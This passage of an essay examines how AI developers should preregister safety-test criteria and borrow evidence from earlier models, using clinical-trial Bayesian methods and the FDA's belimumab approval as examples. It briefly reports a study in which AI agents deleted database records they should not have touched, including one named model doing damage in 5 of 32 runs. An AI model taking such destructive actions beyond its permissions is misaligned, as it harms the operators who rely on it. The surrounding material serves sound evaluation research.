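Kaur's method for setting those criteria shows why it matters when they are set. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1% of prompts, which would be unacceptable, or 0.5%, which would be tolerable. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the 1% rate fall about 14-fold. Whether that is enough to justify release depends, as in the FDA's loss-based method, on how many times worse the developer considers an unsafe release than a needless delay. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the developer could release the model with a ratio of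 10 but not with a ratio of 20. Both ratios are easy to defend, so a developer that sets the ratio after seeing the results can decide whether the model passes.

However, the proposal has a gap because Kaur wants developers to register "before deployment decisions are made", which could be after testing. A company could run its tests in March, write its criteria in April, decide in May and comply in full. Kaur's reporting template is stricter on one item, the smallest effect the test could detect, which developers must specify in advance.

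### Registration after an informal look

AI developers could easily get around even a rule that required registration before testing. A drug company cannot see its trial's results before it treats the patients, but an AI developer can run a test, adjust the plan, register it and run the official test within a few days, and the registration would appear to be in perfect order.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a way round this. (P-hacking is the usual name for data dredging with significance tests.) Researchers work out their procedure on existing models, register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released. That model doesn't exist when they register the procedure, so nobody can take an informal look at it first.

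Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a human or AI, and the team assumed that humans wrote them all. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories, where the later day had no real advantage. The team tried 11 settings, varying the prompts and other details, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a setting as producing a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

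Most false findings disappeared on the next model, including 17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice by registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the release of Grok 4.20, the model they ran it on. Seven settings had produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

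The diary figure is close to what chance alone would produce. A model that guessed at random would choose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so roughly seven in ten false findings would disappear by chance. Thomas and colleagues set the bar low on purpose so that they could detect small shifts. In the review task, about one in nine valid combinations of model and setting produced a false finding, but settings that had produced one did so again on the next model about one time in four. This suggests that some settings tend to produce false findings across models. The protocol mainly exposes results that were luck, as a fresh sample would, and it protects less against a bias that several models share.

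The protection against false findings comes from committing to a single setting in advance. Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false finding under at least one of the 11 settings. A researcher who was free to search the settings could have found one.

Neither task was a safety test, but the idea suits AI developers well because they know another model is coming. A company could register the thresholds and weights for its next model when it publishes the results for the current one. It would have to register them before it first tests any partly trained version, since those scores would also give it an informal look at the results. This fits the older practice that Feakins and colleagues describe, in which engineers build the safety case alongside the system.

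Outsiders would also need to know when the testing took place, because a registration date alone is little evidence that choices were fixed beforehand. Researchers often leave the test date out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that only 18.4% of the academic evaluations of language models they could read in full gave one.

A developer might instead register ten plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries already have partial defences against this. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a set period.

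### Threats and faults that nobody foresaw

A plan can cover only what its writers thought of. Partway through testing, testers may discover a new way past a safeguard or find that the automatic grader is broken. Pre-specification would be dangerous if it meant ignoring such discoveries.

In fields that practise preregistration, researchers divide a study into a confirmatory part, which follows the registered plan, and an exploratory part, where they may look at anything as long as they label it. In safety testing, an unplanned discovery that a model is dangerous should be able to stop a release, because the main worry is passing a dangerous model and a company has little reason to search for evidence against its own product. An unplanned argument that the model is safe after all deserves much less weight.

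*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows how this division works when the results are awkward. The study gave AI agents access to simulated company databases and counted how often they did damage, for instance by deleting records they should not have touched. It covered nine models and 2,128 runs. Before running three of the models for the first time, Khurdi registered which results would confirm or demote each claim.

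One claim was that a single clean run is weak evidence of safety. In the models used to develop the method, 13 combinations of model and task sometimes led to damage, and a single run of these combinations was clean 80% of the time. On the three new models the figure was 57.5%. That is consistent with the claim, but it was based on only five such combinations and the plan required at least eight, so Khurdi reported the result as underpowered, not as confirmation.

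The study also included two stronger models, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in 5 of 32 runs on one task. This result also supported Khurdi's argument, but it could not count towards the confirmed total because the plan had classed both models as exploratory. Khurdi also had to demote an initially favoured finding under the registered criteria. An author who set the criteria afterwards would be unlikely to make all three of these decisions.

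Faults in the test itself need a different treatment, because correcting them can make a model look safer. Gringras found that an error in the code for reading answers had created a false gap of 48 percentage points on one test. Sticking to the plan would not have justified leaving the error in. A more serious fault was that the questions registered to measure sycophancy turned out to be factual ones about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism. Gringras registered an addendum with proper sycophancy questions and kept the old ones to check whether scaffolds disturb factual recall.

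The study's log lists nine points on which the plan and the work differed at some stage, among them a new statistical model and a sixth AI model. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras reused questions from the main study although the plan called for new ones, and didn't run the registered tests. The paper presents the follow-up results as descriptive only. The number of departures weakens the claim that the plan governed the study. But readers know about each departure and can decide which ones matter, which they couldn't do without a plan to compare with the work.

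McCaslin and colleagues also accept that a developer may change a registered interpretation when new facts emerge, if it acknowledges the change. This brings the strict view closer to the view that developers may revise their analysis openly, but the two still differ on the default. Under the strict view, the registered analysis remains the main result, as it did when Rebiotix presented its flawed planned analysis first and the corrected version beside it.

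### Vague plans and bad tests

A company could register a promise to withhold any model that gives novices "meaningful help" with biological weapons, and then decide after the tests what counts as meaningful. The promise would not constrain the company, even though it was registered before testing. One way to detect this problem is to ask whether two strangers, given the plan and the results, would reach the same verdict on whether to withhold the model.

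McCaslin and colleagues offer an example text that comes close to this standard. In it, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. These include the AI model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, the model improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and testers getting past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. However, one condition depends on how many scenarios are marked as a "major" increase in threat in the developer's own testing, which leaves some room for judgement, though much less than a purely verbal threshold does.

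A good plan also has to specify seemingly minor details, such as what to count. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its 2023 model Claude 2. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. The report doesn't give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which could be between about 0.2% and 1.2%. If the threshold were 1%, the model could therefore fail when prompts are counted but pass when responses are.

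Specific plans also let people notice when researchers fall short of them. Gringras registered an analysis of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of choices but ran one set of 18 and another of 384. If the plan had promised only "extensive robustness checks", nobody would have commented on the shortfall.

The hardest objection is that a developer can register a precise plan, follow it exactly and still learn nothing, because the test is bad. Simonsohn accepts this. He, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson defended registration in a 2021 paper, but they conceded in its title that registration is "neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science". Gringras could have run the whole study exactly as registered with the first set of sycophancy questions and measured nothing about sycophancy.

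Making the plan public makes some bad tests easier to spot, especially those that are too small. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a model that produces harmful output on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. If a developer registers a plan to use 520 prompts to detect harms as rare as one in a thousand, anyone can do this calculation and object while there is still time to write more prompts.

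## The case for letting the data set the weight by a stated rule

Registering a weight early proves that nobody chose it to fit the result, but it doesn't make the weight right. While a developer is still planning its tests, nobody knows how well the old model's record applies to the new model, so any fixed weight is a guess. The new results help show how well it applies. Suppose an old safeguard failed in 2 of 200 attempts and its successor fails in 10 of 100. The old record was a poor guide, but a developer whose plan requires counting it in full would pool the two records and report a failure rate of 4% instead of 10%.

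Supporters of data-driven weighting would therefore have the developer register, instead of a fixed weight, a rule that lowers the weight when old and new results disagree. *Elastic Priors to Dynamically Borrow Information from Historical Data in Clinical Trials* (Jiang, Nie and Yuan, 2020) compares simulated small trials with and without such a rule. When the old data matched the new control group, the rule raised the chance of detecting an effective drug from 66% to 93%. A fixed full weight offers a similar gain, but it keeps borrowing from the old data when they match poorly.

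### The power prior

The weights in the earlier examples are a simple case of the power prior, which has the formula

prior(*θ*) ∝ *L*(*θ*)ʷ × *π*₀(*θ*).

Here *θ* is the failure rate, *L*(*θ*) is the probability of the old results if the rate were *θ*, and *π*₀ is a vague prior from before any testing. The exponent *w* is the weight. With 2 failures in 200 attempts, *L*(*θ*) is proportional to *θ*²(1 − *θ*)¹⁹⁸. Setting *w* to one half turns this into *θ*(1 − *θ*)⁹⁹, the same as for 1 failure in 100 attempts.

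An analyst who doesn't want to pick *w* can treat it as unknown, give it a prior and use Bayes' theorem to update it along with the failure rate. This is the normalized power prior. "Normalized" refers to a correction that keeps the prior on *w* from depending on the old data, as *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) explains.

The method is principled, but its estimate of the exponent changes very slowly as data arrive. Suppose all exponents between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, so the average is 0.5, and the new model then fails exactly as often as the old one, once in 100 attempts. The average exponent rises only to about 0.58. This happens because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, each dataset counts as one observation when we estimate how far two datasets agree, however many patients or attempts it contains. One old dataset and one new one therefore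 provide just two observations.

### The robust mixture prior

A robust mixture prior combines two priors. One comes from the old record and the other is vague, as if the old record didn't exist. The developer gives the first a starting weight *w*, which here is the probability that the old record applies, and the second gets 1 − *w*. After the test, the weight becomes

*w*·*m*₁ / (*w*·*m*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*m*₀),

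where *m*₁ is the probability that the first prior gave to the observed data and *m*₀ is the probability that the vague prior gave to them. The final posterior is a blend in these proportions of the answer with full borrowing and the answer with none.

Suppose a 50% starting weight on the Beta(2, 198) prior from the old record, with the rest on a vague prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. For 100 attempts, the vague prior gives every number of failures from 0 to 100 the same probability, about 0.0099. If the new model fails once, *m*₁ is 0.298 and the weight on the old record rises to 97%. If it fails 10 times, *m*₁ is 0.00007 and the weight drops below 1%.

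With 4 failures, the weight rises to 73%, even though the new rate is four times the old one. This happens because the vague prior put most of its probability on counts such as 40 or 90, which nobody expected, and little on 4. A vague prior concentrated on low failure rates would give 4 failures more probability, so the old record would get less weight. The developer therefore has to choose the width of the vague prior as well as the starting weight. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) examines how these two choices interact.

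### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, the kind that Rebiotix used for REBYOTA, gives each study its own true rate and assumes that all these rates come from one common distribution:

*θⱼ* ~ Normal(*μ*, *τ*²).

The rates are usually on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of failure). The average across studies is *μ*, and *τ* measures how much the studies differ. If both were known, the estimate for the new study would be

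*B*·*μ* + (1 − *B*)·*y*, with *B* = *s*²/(*s*² + *τ*²),

where *y* is the new study's own result and *s* is its standard error. *B* is the weight on the family average. It is one half when *τ* equals *s*, and it shrinks as the studies spread out or the new study grows.

In practice the analyst has to estimate *τ*, and two or three studies provide little evidence of how much studies differ in general. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior on *τ*, and Chen and colleagues identify the prior's scale as the setting that controls most of the borrowing. One version, the meta-analytic predictive prior, uses only the old studies to predict the next study's rate. The analyst can write that prediction down in full before the new study begins, which helps when a regulator wants to see it.

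Somebody also has to decide which studies belong in the family. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) reviews several methods, including a multisource exchangeability model, which uses the data to make part of this decision. The model averages over every combination of sources that might share a rate with the new study.

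Suppose a developer has two earlier models, one that failed 2 times in 200 attempts and another that failed 10 times in 200, and a new model that fails 4 times in 100. The new model may share its failure rate with both earlier models, either one or neither. If these four possibilities are equally likely beforehand and the priors on the rates are flat, the new model shares its rate with the safer model with probability 66% and with the riskier one with probability 86%. A developer who hoped to borrow only from the safer model would have to borrow from the riskier one too. But the calculation can only weigh the models that the developer enters. Ohigashi and colleagues recommend reporting how much an analysis borrowed from each source as well as in total, and such a report would at least show which sources the developer included.

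### Elastic priors and estimated weights

An elastic prior turns a measure of disagreement directly into a weight. Jiang and colleagues mainly use a formula equivalent to

weight = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *T* is the measure of disagreement, *h* is the value of *T* at which the weight falls to one half, and *b* sets how steeply it falls. For failure rates they use the chi-square statistic for *T*. It is zero when the two rates are equal, and about 3.1 for 2 failures in 200 against 4 in 100. They also offer a version with a single cutoff, which borrows everything below it and nothing above it. The earlier rule that halved the weight when two rates differed by more than one percentage point was a crude relative of this.

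To set *h* and *b*, experts first name a difference so large that borrowing would be wrong. The statistician then simulates new datasets that match the old one and others that differ from it by that amount, and chooses *h* and *b* so that the weight is typically about 0.99 for the matching datasets and 0.01 for the others. The definition of "typically" depends on a score that weighs missed benefits against false positives. Jiang and colleagues also chose the penalties in this score. In their simulations, each extra percentage point of false positives lowered the score as much as one point of lost power (the chance of detecting a real effect) until the false positive rate reached 10%, and three times as much after that.

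The choice of disagreement measure also matters. Penn (2026) offers five measures in *bayprior*, a software package for documenting priors, and shows that all of them depend on the distance between the prior and the new data relative to their spreads, though they can still give different impressions. Suppose the prior is based on 2 failures in 200 and the new data show 4 in 100. If only the prior's spread counts, the new rate is 4.3 standard deviations from the old one, which suggests a serious conflict. If the uncertainty in the new rate counts too, the distance falls to 1.4 standard deviations, which suggests no serious conflict.

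Other methods estimate the weight itself. Empirical Bayes picks the exponent under which the new data would have been most probable. In the same example, with a flat starting prior, that exponent is about 0.2. A self-adapting mixture (SAM) starts from the robust mixture but computes the starting weight from the data. The analyst names a difference *δ* that would matter, and the starting weight is

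*R* / (1 + *R*),

where *R* is the probability of the new data if the rate has not changed, divided by their probability if it has moved by *δ*. With *δ* at three percentage points, the starting weight in the example is about 7%, where the fixed mixture started from 50%.

*A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024) compared SAM with four other formulas for the weight, including empirical Bayes. When the old and new control groups differed, the old data shifted the estimate much more under SAM than under the others. The paper concludes that a design needs an overall cap on borrowing, and someone has to choose that number too.

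| Method | What sets the final weight | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Power prior, fixed exponent | The analyst | The exponent |
| Normalized power prior | Bayes' theorem | The prior on the exponent |
| Robust mixture | Bayes' theorem | The starting weight and the width of the vague prior |
| Hierarchical model | Bayes' theorem | The prior on how much studies differ |
| Elastic prior | A formula applied to the disagreement | The measure, the halfway point and the steepness |
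| Empirical Bayes | The best fit to the new data | The family of priors and any cap |
| Self-adapting mixture | A likelihood ratio, then Bayes' theorem | The difference that matters and the vague prior |

Under every method, people also choose the pool of sources and decide which results count as failures.

### What published analyses of AI tests pool

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published the fullest framework of this kind for AI, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper applies hierarchical models to test results and gives three worked examples.

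The first pools results across subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two subject estimates.

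The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, with benchmarks nested within subjects and subjects within models. The third covers four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, and pools results across models, tasks, difficulty levels and amounts of reasoning. Each model attempted each task ten times. Models passed most tasks either every time or never, so the team let every task have its own success rate.

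These examples pool results from models tested side by side and don't add an old model's record to a new model's. Luettgau and colleagues do, however, suggest basing priors on experience with models from the same family or developer. They concede that choosing a prior gives researchers freedom, but reply that others can criticise a prior once it is written down.

One of Luettgau and colleagues' own priors deserves that criticism. In their first example, the prior on how much subjects differ puts about 95% of its probability on a spread below 0.2 in log-odds, or roughly five percentage points for scores near 50%. The actual gap between the two subjects was 37 points. The estimates stayed close to the raw scores because thousands of answers outweighed the prior. The same prior would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together if each subject had given only 20 answers. They recommend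 the framework especially for tests with fewer than 20 data points, where the choice of prior matters most.

A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with three other ways of expressing uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. The paper also found that few evaluators use hierarchical models. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly found that a closely related method gave about the same accuracy scores as simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but relied on more assumptions about the data.

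Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, tested borrowing data between model generations, though only on simulated models. They gave eight models known probabilities of success on 30 questions, then shifted those probabilities slightly at random to create eight updated models. The update changed the ranking about 86% of the time. They then ranked the updated models using old results as a prior, with each old trial counting as much as a new one. A little old data helped when there were few new trials. With 16 old trials per question, the old data helped at first but became a disadvantage as new trials accumulated, because it biased the ranking toward the old order. A rule that lowered the weight of old data as it disagreed with the new results might have avoided this, but Hariri and colleagues didn't try one, and they left to later work the question of how much old data to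 use.

A prior may not matter for long when new answers are easy to collect. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) tested forecasts of whether an AI system would answer benchmark questions correctly. Before the system had answered any questions, starting from a language model's estimate of its ability lowered the forecasts' Brier score, a measure of error, from 0.250 (the score of a constant 50% forecast) to 0.221. After about seven answers, the starting point made almost no difference. A prior keeps its influence longer in safety tests for rare failures, because they need far more than seven attempts.

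### Automated tests and human judgement

Developers also combine large automated tests with small amounts of human evidence. The simplest case is grading, where a language model marks every answer and people check a sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that corrects for the grader's mistakes using prediction-powered inference. Suppose the automated grader marks 5% of 2,000 answers as harmful. People check 100 of those answers and find 7 harmful, while the grader had marked 4 of the same 100. The correction adds the difference of three percentage points to the grader's 5%, giving 8%. The method needs no prior on the grader's reliability, because the human sample measures it. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes another framework for assessing automated graders while also answering the research question they were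 grading for.

Borrowing from an automated test to strengthen a human trial is much harder, because a benchmark measures what a model knows about virology, while a trial measures how much the model helps a novice at a laboratory bench. Agreement between graders does not connect the two, however strong it is. An analyst would need a formula that turns a benchmark score into an expected improvement for novices. To estimate that formula, the analyst would need results from several models that had gone through both kinds of test. Without those results, the data-driven weight would depend on a guessed formula.

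### Similarity between generations

Most of these methods assume that the old and new studies are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, an analyst would have no reason to expect a higher rate from one than from another. That is often reasonable for two trials of the same placebo, but usually not for the capabilities of successive AI models, because developers build each model to be more capable than the last. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a hierarchical model that ignores the order of release makes the newest AI model look safer than it is, because it pulls that model's score towards the lower scores of its predecessors.

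In the potential bias models that Ohigashi and colleagues describe, the old rate equals the new rate plus a bias, and analysts normally assume that the bias is probably close to zero. A developer could allow for a trend by centring the bias on the improvement it expects from one generation to the next. That is more realistic, but it makes the result depend on a forecast of progress, which would miss a sudden jump.

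Evidence about safeguards is a better candidate for borrowing than evidence about capabilities. If a company puts the same screening program in front of two models, the program's record with the first is relevant to the second, although attackers may have improved in the meantime. Hariri and colleagues suggest two other close pairs: a model and its compressed version, and a base model and a further-trained version.

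A developer could turn conditions for borrowing like those in Anthropic's February risk report into a rule that sets the weight from facts it knows before the safety tests, such as the training method and general benchmark scores. Drug statisticians do something similar when they borrow only from earlier patients whose age and medical history resemble those of the new patients. Chen and colleagues warn that this corrects only for measured characteristics, and that outcomes can change over time for other reasons, such as doctors getting better at giving the standard treatment.

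A rule that compares the safety results themselves can detect such a drift, but only with enough new data. If a new model's safeguard fails 10% of the time, ten attempts will produce no failures about 35% of the time. The results then look consistent with an old failure rate of 1%, and the rule borrows heavily. Developers gain most from borrowing when new tests are scarce, as in trials with human participants, but scarce tests also provide the least evidence about whether to borrow. The rule works well when attempts are easy to run, but the developer could then run more of them instead of borrowing.

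### The objection that the data count twice

Some of these methods count the new data twice by design, just as a developer does by picking a prior after seeing the results. Mariani, Golchi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* that critics may call this double use of the data. In a trial with a single analysis, a prior based on similarity cannot be set until the results are in.

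The self-adapting mixture uses the same data twice. In the example with 4 failures in 100 attempts, those failures set the starting weight at 7%, and the mixture formula then uses them again to raise the weight to about 17%. Empirical Bayes has a related fault, because it treats the exponent of 0.2 as known when the data only weakly favour it over nearby values. In both cases the posterior may be more or less certain than the evidence justifies.

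A robust mixture with a starting weight fixed in advance doesn't have this fault. The 50% was a prior probability, stated before the test, that the old record applied, and Bayes' theorem turned it into 73% in a single update. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026), which uses a self-adapting mixture, notes that its prior becomes the ordinary robust mixture if the weights are fixed beforehand, so the dispute is only about where the starting weight comes from. Chen and colleagues likewise class self-adapting mixtures and elastic priors as empirical Bayes, because the prior depends on the new outcomes. In the normalized power prior, the hierarchical model and the robust mixture, the new outcomes enter only through the likelihood.

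The objection is correct, but it concerns what the posterior probability means, not how much freedom the developer has. A developer that registers an elastic prior in full cannot adjust the weight afterwards, and the same is true of one that registers a mixture. *A Bayesian predictive framework for adaptive interim-analysis timing with robust borrowing* (Long, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the sponsor fixes the whole borrowing rule before a phase III trial and calibrates it by simulation, while the influence of the phase II data changes as results arrive.

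Mariani and colleagues propose to avoid the double use by analysing the trial in stages. The first batch of data leads to no decision and only helps to set the prior for the second stage. Each later prior depends on the batches before it, so the newest batch counts once. But each update uses all the trial's data so far, which means the earlier batches still count twice, once through the weight and once directly.

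A developer could close that gap by using one batch of attacks only to set the weight and leaving it out of the update. Losing a hundred automated attacks hardly matters, but in a trial that measures how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, this approach could mean leaving out the results of a large share of the participants.

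## The case for revising the analysis openly

On the third view, a developer that meets a problem it didn't plan for may change its analysis after seeing the results, as long as readers can see what it changed and how much difference the change makes.

The statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) take a version of this position in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. They say sponsors should state the prior clearly and readers should be able to assess its influence on the result. They also want sponsors to pre-specify the data model, which describes how the results arise from the true effect and the way the trial measures it. But they would scrutinise both the prior and the data model once the results are in, and accept that either may need revising. They are stricter about success criteria, which they want agreed in advance.

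The safeguard example also has a data model, which assumes that every attack has the same chance of getting through. Suppose the 100 attempts used ten methods of attack, ten times each, and all 4 failures came from one method. If the assumption were true, all four failures would come from a single method only about once in 1,900 tests. The developer should drop the assumption and report that one method got through in 4 of 10 attempts, because reporting only the planned average, 4%, would hide the most important result.

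The prior can fail a similar check. If the old record of 2 failures in 200 applied in full, the chance of 4 or more failures in 100 new attempts would be about 4%. A chance that low is a reason to ask whether the old testers were less skilled. Gelman and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, in which analysts simulate data from the fitted model and look for systematic differences from the real data.

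The biostatistician Frank Harrell, who worked for the FDA for eight of the past ten years, agrees with them. In comments Gelman published as *Frank Harrell on why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), Harrell says the agency's reviewers understand priors well but are sometimes too ready to accept conventional methods, such as a standard t-test on percentage changes in a four-point pain scale. A reader who examined only the prior would miss problems like that.

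### Why the success criterion stays fixed

Gelman and colleagues don't explain why they treat success criteria differently, but there are good reasons to. A prior and a data model describe the world, and results can show that the description is wrong. A threshold of 3% is the developer's choice about how much risk to accept. Four failures in 100 attempts can't show that 3% was too strict, although new evidence about the harm that failures cause might.

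A fixed threshold also makes other changes easier to check. If a developer changes only the prior, a reader can restore the old one and see whether the model still passes. The reader first has to work out which standard the model was supposed to meet if the threshold has changed too.

In a blog post about the FDA draft, Witold Więcek wrote that drug companies in some sense want rules that limit their own choices, because they invest so much in trials that they want predictability. An AI developer that judges its own models has less need for predictability, since no regulator can surprise it with a new standard.

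Revising a prior is more awkward than revising a data model, because a prior is supposed to reflect what was known before the test. A developer might learn afterwards that the old record came from unskilled attackers. This fact about the old test would have changed the prior if anyone had known it earlier. But a developer that disliked the result could go looking for such a fact, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. A developer that revises its prior should therefore report the result under both the original and the revised prior.

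### The argument that intentions don't matter

Some Bayesians defend flexibility on the stronger ground that, given the prior and the data, the posterior is the same whatever the analyst intended to do. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, quote Harrell's view that "the stopping rule is unimportant when interpreting the final evidence".

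Suppose one tester plans 100 attacks and sees 4 failures, while another plans to stop at the fourth failure and reaches it on the hundredth attack. A conventional test of whether the true failure rate could be as high as 10% gives the first tester a p-value of 0.024 and the second 0.008, because the two plans allowed for different outcomes. Bayes' theorem gives both testers the same posterior if they start from the same prior.

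This matters most when analysts decide whether to collect more data after seeing the results, which statisticians call optional stopping. The earlier developer started with a flat prior and had to be 95% sure that the failure rate was below 3%. It can pass with 98 attempts and no failures, a result that a safeguard with a failure rate of exactly 3% achieves about 5% of the time. If the developer can continue after a failure, and pass with one failure in 156 attempts or two in 207, that safeguard's chance of passing rises to 9.5%.

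Harrell's side would reply that nobody knows the true rate, so the useful question is how often a stated probability of 95% turns out to be right. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, used simulations to argue that looking early does not make such probabilities less reliable. In one set of 40,000 simulated experiments, half had no effect and half had an effect drawn at random from the prior. Rouder kept adding observations until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or the sample reached 25. The final odds still matched how often each hypothesis had produced such a result.

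The simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, ran similar experiments with the true effects fixed. The stated odds were slightly off when the sample size was also fixed and much further off with optional stopping. Experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence on average.

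Rouder's result therefore protects only analysts who believe their priors, and many don't. De Heide and Grünwald describe a standard prior for a coin's bias, under which the coin is ten times as likely to land almost always on the same side as to be within a percentage point of fair. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the coin almost always lands on the same side and loses a dollar if it is within a percentage point of fair. When they asked several Bayesians who use the prior, most refused. The flat prior in the safeguard example is no more believable, because it gives a 50% chance that more than half of all attacks succeed.

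Some priors depend on the planned sample size, so an analyst who stops early no longer knows which prior to use. *Safe Testing* (2019) concludes that a pure Bayesian is not allowed to stop early with such a prior. It also develops measures of evidence, called E-variables, some of which control the type I error rate no matter when the analyst stops.

Kristensen and Parner question whether the posterior can always ignore the stopping rule. They imagine two investigators with identical data, one of whom would have stopped halfway if the early average had exceeded a threshold. The usual Bayesian analysis gives both the same answer, but it assumes the threshold is unrelated to the true effect. If the two are related, the posterior needs a correction much like the conventional one. They could easily be related in AI testing, because a developer that privately expects poor results might choose a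 lenient threshold.

The argument supports a developer that runs more attacks than it planned and reports them all, provided it believed its prior. It doesn't defend a developer that waits for the results and then picks a prior, or a weight for the old record, to suit them. In the safeguard example, the answers with and without the old record both follow from Bayes' theorem, so the theorem can't show which prior described what the developer knew beforehand. Harrell accepts this, and regards changing the prior once patterns appear in the data as cheating.

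Harrell would also deal with repeated chances of success by raising the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, which makes an assertion harder to meet. The abstract of his talk *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) attributes the problem to "assertions that are too easy to be true" and rejects arbitrary adjustments afterwards. His approach makes it even more important to settle the success criterion before the results arrive.

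### Tipping points and the belimumab trial

A developer that changes its weight after the test can still publish a tipping-point analysis, which finds the weight at which the conclusion changes. In the safeguard example, the average failure rate with weight *w* is

(4 + 2*w*) / (100 + 200*w*),

which equals 3% when *w* is 1/4. The model passes if an old attempt counts for more than a quarter of a new one. If the developer must be 95% sure that the rate is below 3%, no weight from 0 to 1 is enough, and there is nothing to argue about.

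The FDA used such an analysis to assess belimumab, a drug for the autoimmune disease lupus. It had approved the drug for adults in 2011 and required a trial in children, but lupus is rare in children and the company, Human Genome Sciences, enrolled only 93. The FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-Disciplinary Review and Evaluation* reports that 52.8% of the children on the drug had responded after a year, compared with 43.6% on placebo. The odds of responding were 1.5 times as high on the drug as on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio was 0.6 to 3.5, so the trial alone could not rule out that the drug was worse than placebo.

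On December 14, 2018, seven weeks after receiving the company's application, FDA asked it to borrow from two adult trials. The prior was a robust mixture. One part summarised the adult trials, where the odds ratio was about 1.6. The other was sceptical, centred on no effect and worth only one child in each group. FDA asked for the posterior probability that the drug works in children at every weight from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05. These are some of the company's results:

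| Weight on adult trials | Probability that the drug works in children | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.63 to 3.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.79 to 2.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.99 to 2.18 |
| 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.21 to 2.05 |
| 1 | over 0.99 | 1.27 to 2.01 |

The probability first exceeded 97.5% at a weight of 0.55. FDA's statisticians repeated the analysis, adjusting for age and disease activity, and found the same weight.

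FDA interpreted this weight as the probability that the drug works about as well in children as in adults. Its reviewers considered a probability of 55% or more reasonable because they expected the disease and the response to treatment to be similar in both groups. The trials also used the same dose and measure of success, and blood levels of the drug were similar. Other results from the children's trial also favoured the drug, with severe flares in 22.6% of the children who received it and 42.5% of those on placebo. In April 2019, it became the first lupus treatment FDA approved for children.

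The approval relied heavily on the adult trials. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a weight of 0.55 would have given a probability of about 91% that the drug works in children, even if the children had done no better on it than on placebo. That would have been below the 97.5% standard, but it is high for a trial with no observed benefit.

The tipping point also depended on the sceptical part of the prior, which was very wide. It gave about a 10% chance that the drug changes the odds of responding more than 100-fold in either direction. As with the vague prior in the safeguard mixture, this width shifted the weight strongly towards the borrowed evidence. A narrower sceptical prior, with a 95% probability that the odds ratio was between about 1/7 and 7, would have raised the tipping point to roughly 0.75. The reviewers would then have had to decide whether they were 75% sure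 that children respond like adults. FDA examined every possible weight, but a different sceptical prior could still have changed the verdict.

*Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children* (2019), by FDA reviewers Pottackal, Travis and colleagues, says this Bayesian approach may help with rare childhood diseases "especially if pre-specified". FDA's later case study of belimumab, *LEADER 3D*, advises companies to plan this kind of borrowing before they see the data.

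### Running every reasonable combination

A tipping-point analysis usually varies one choice and holds the others fixed. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. The specification curve that Gringras used is a closely related method.

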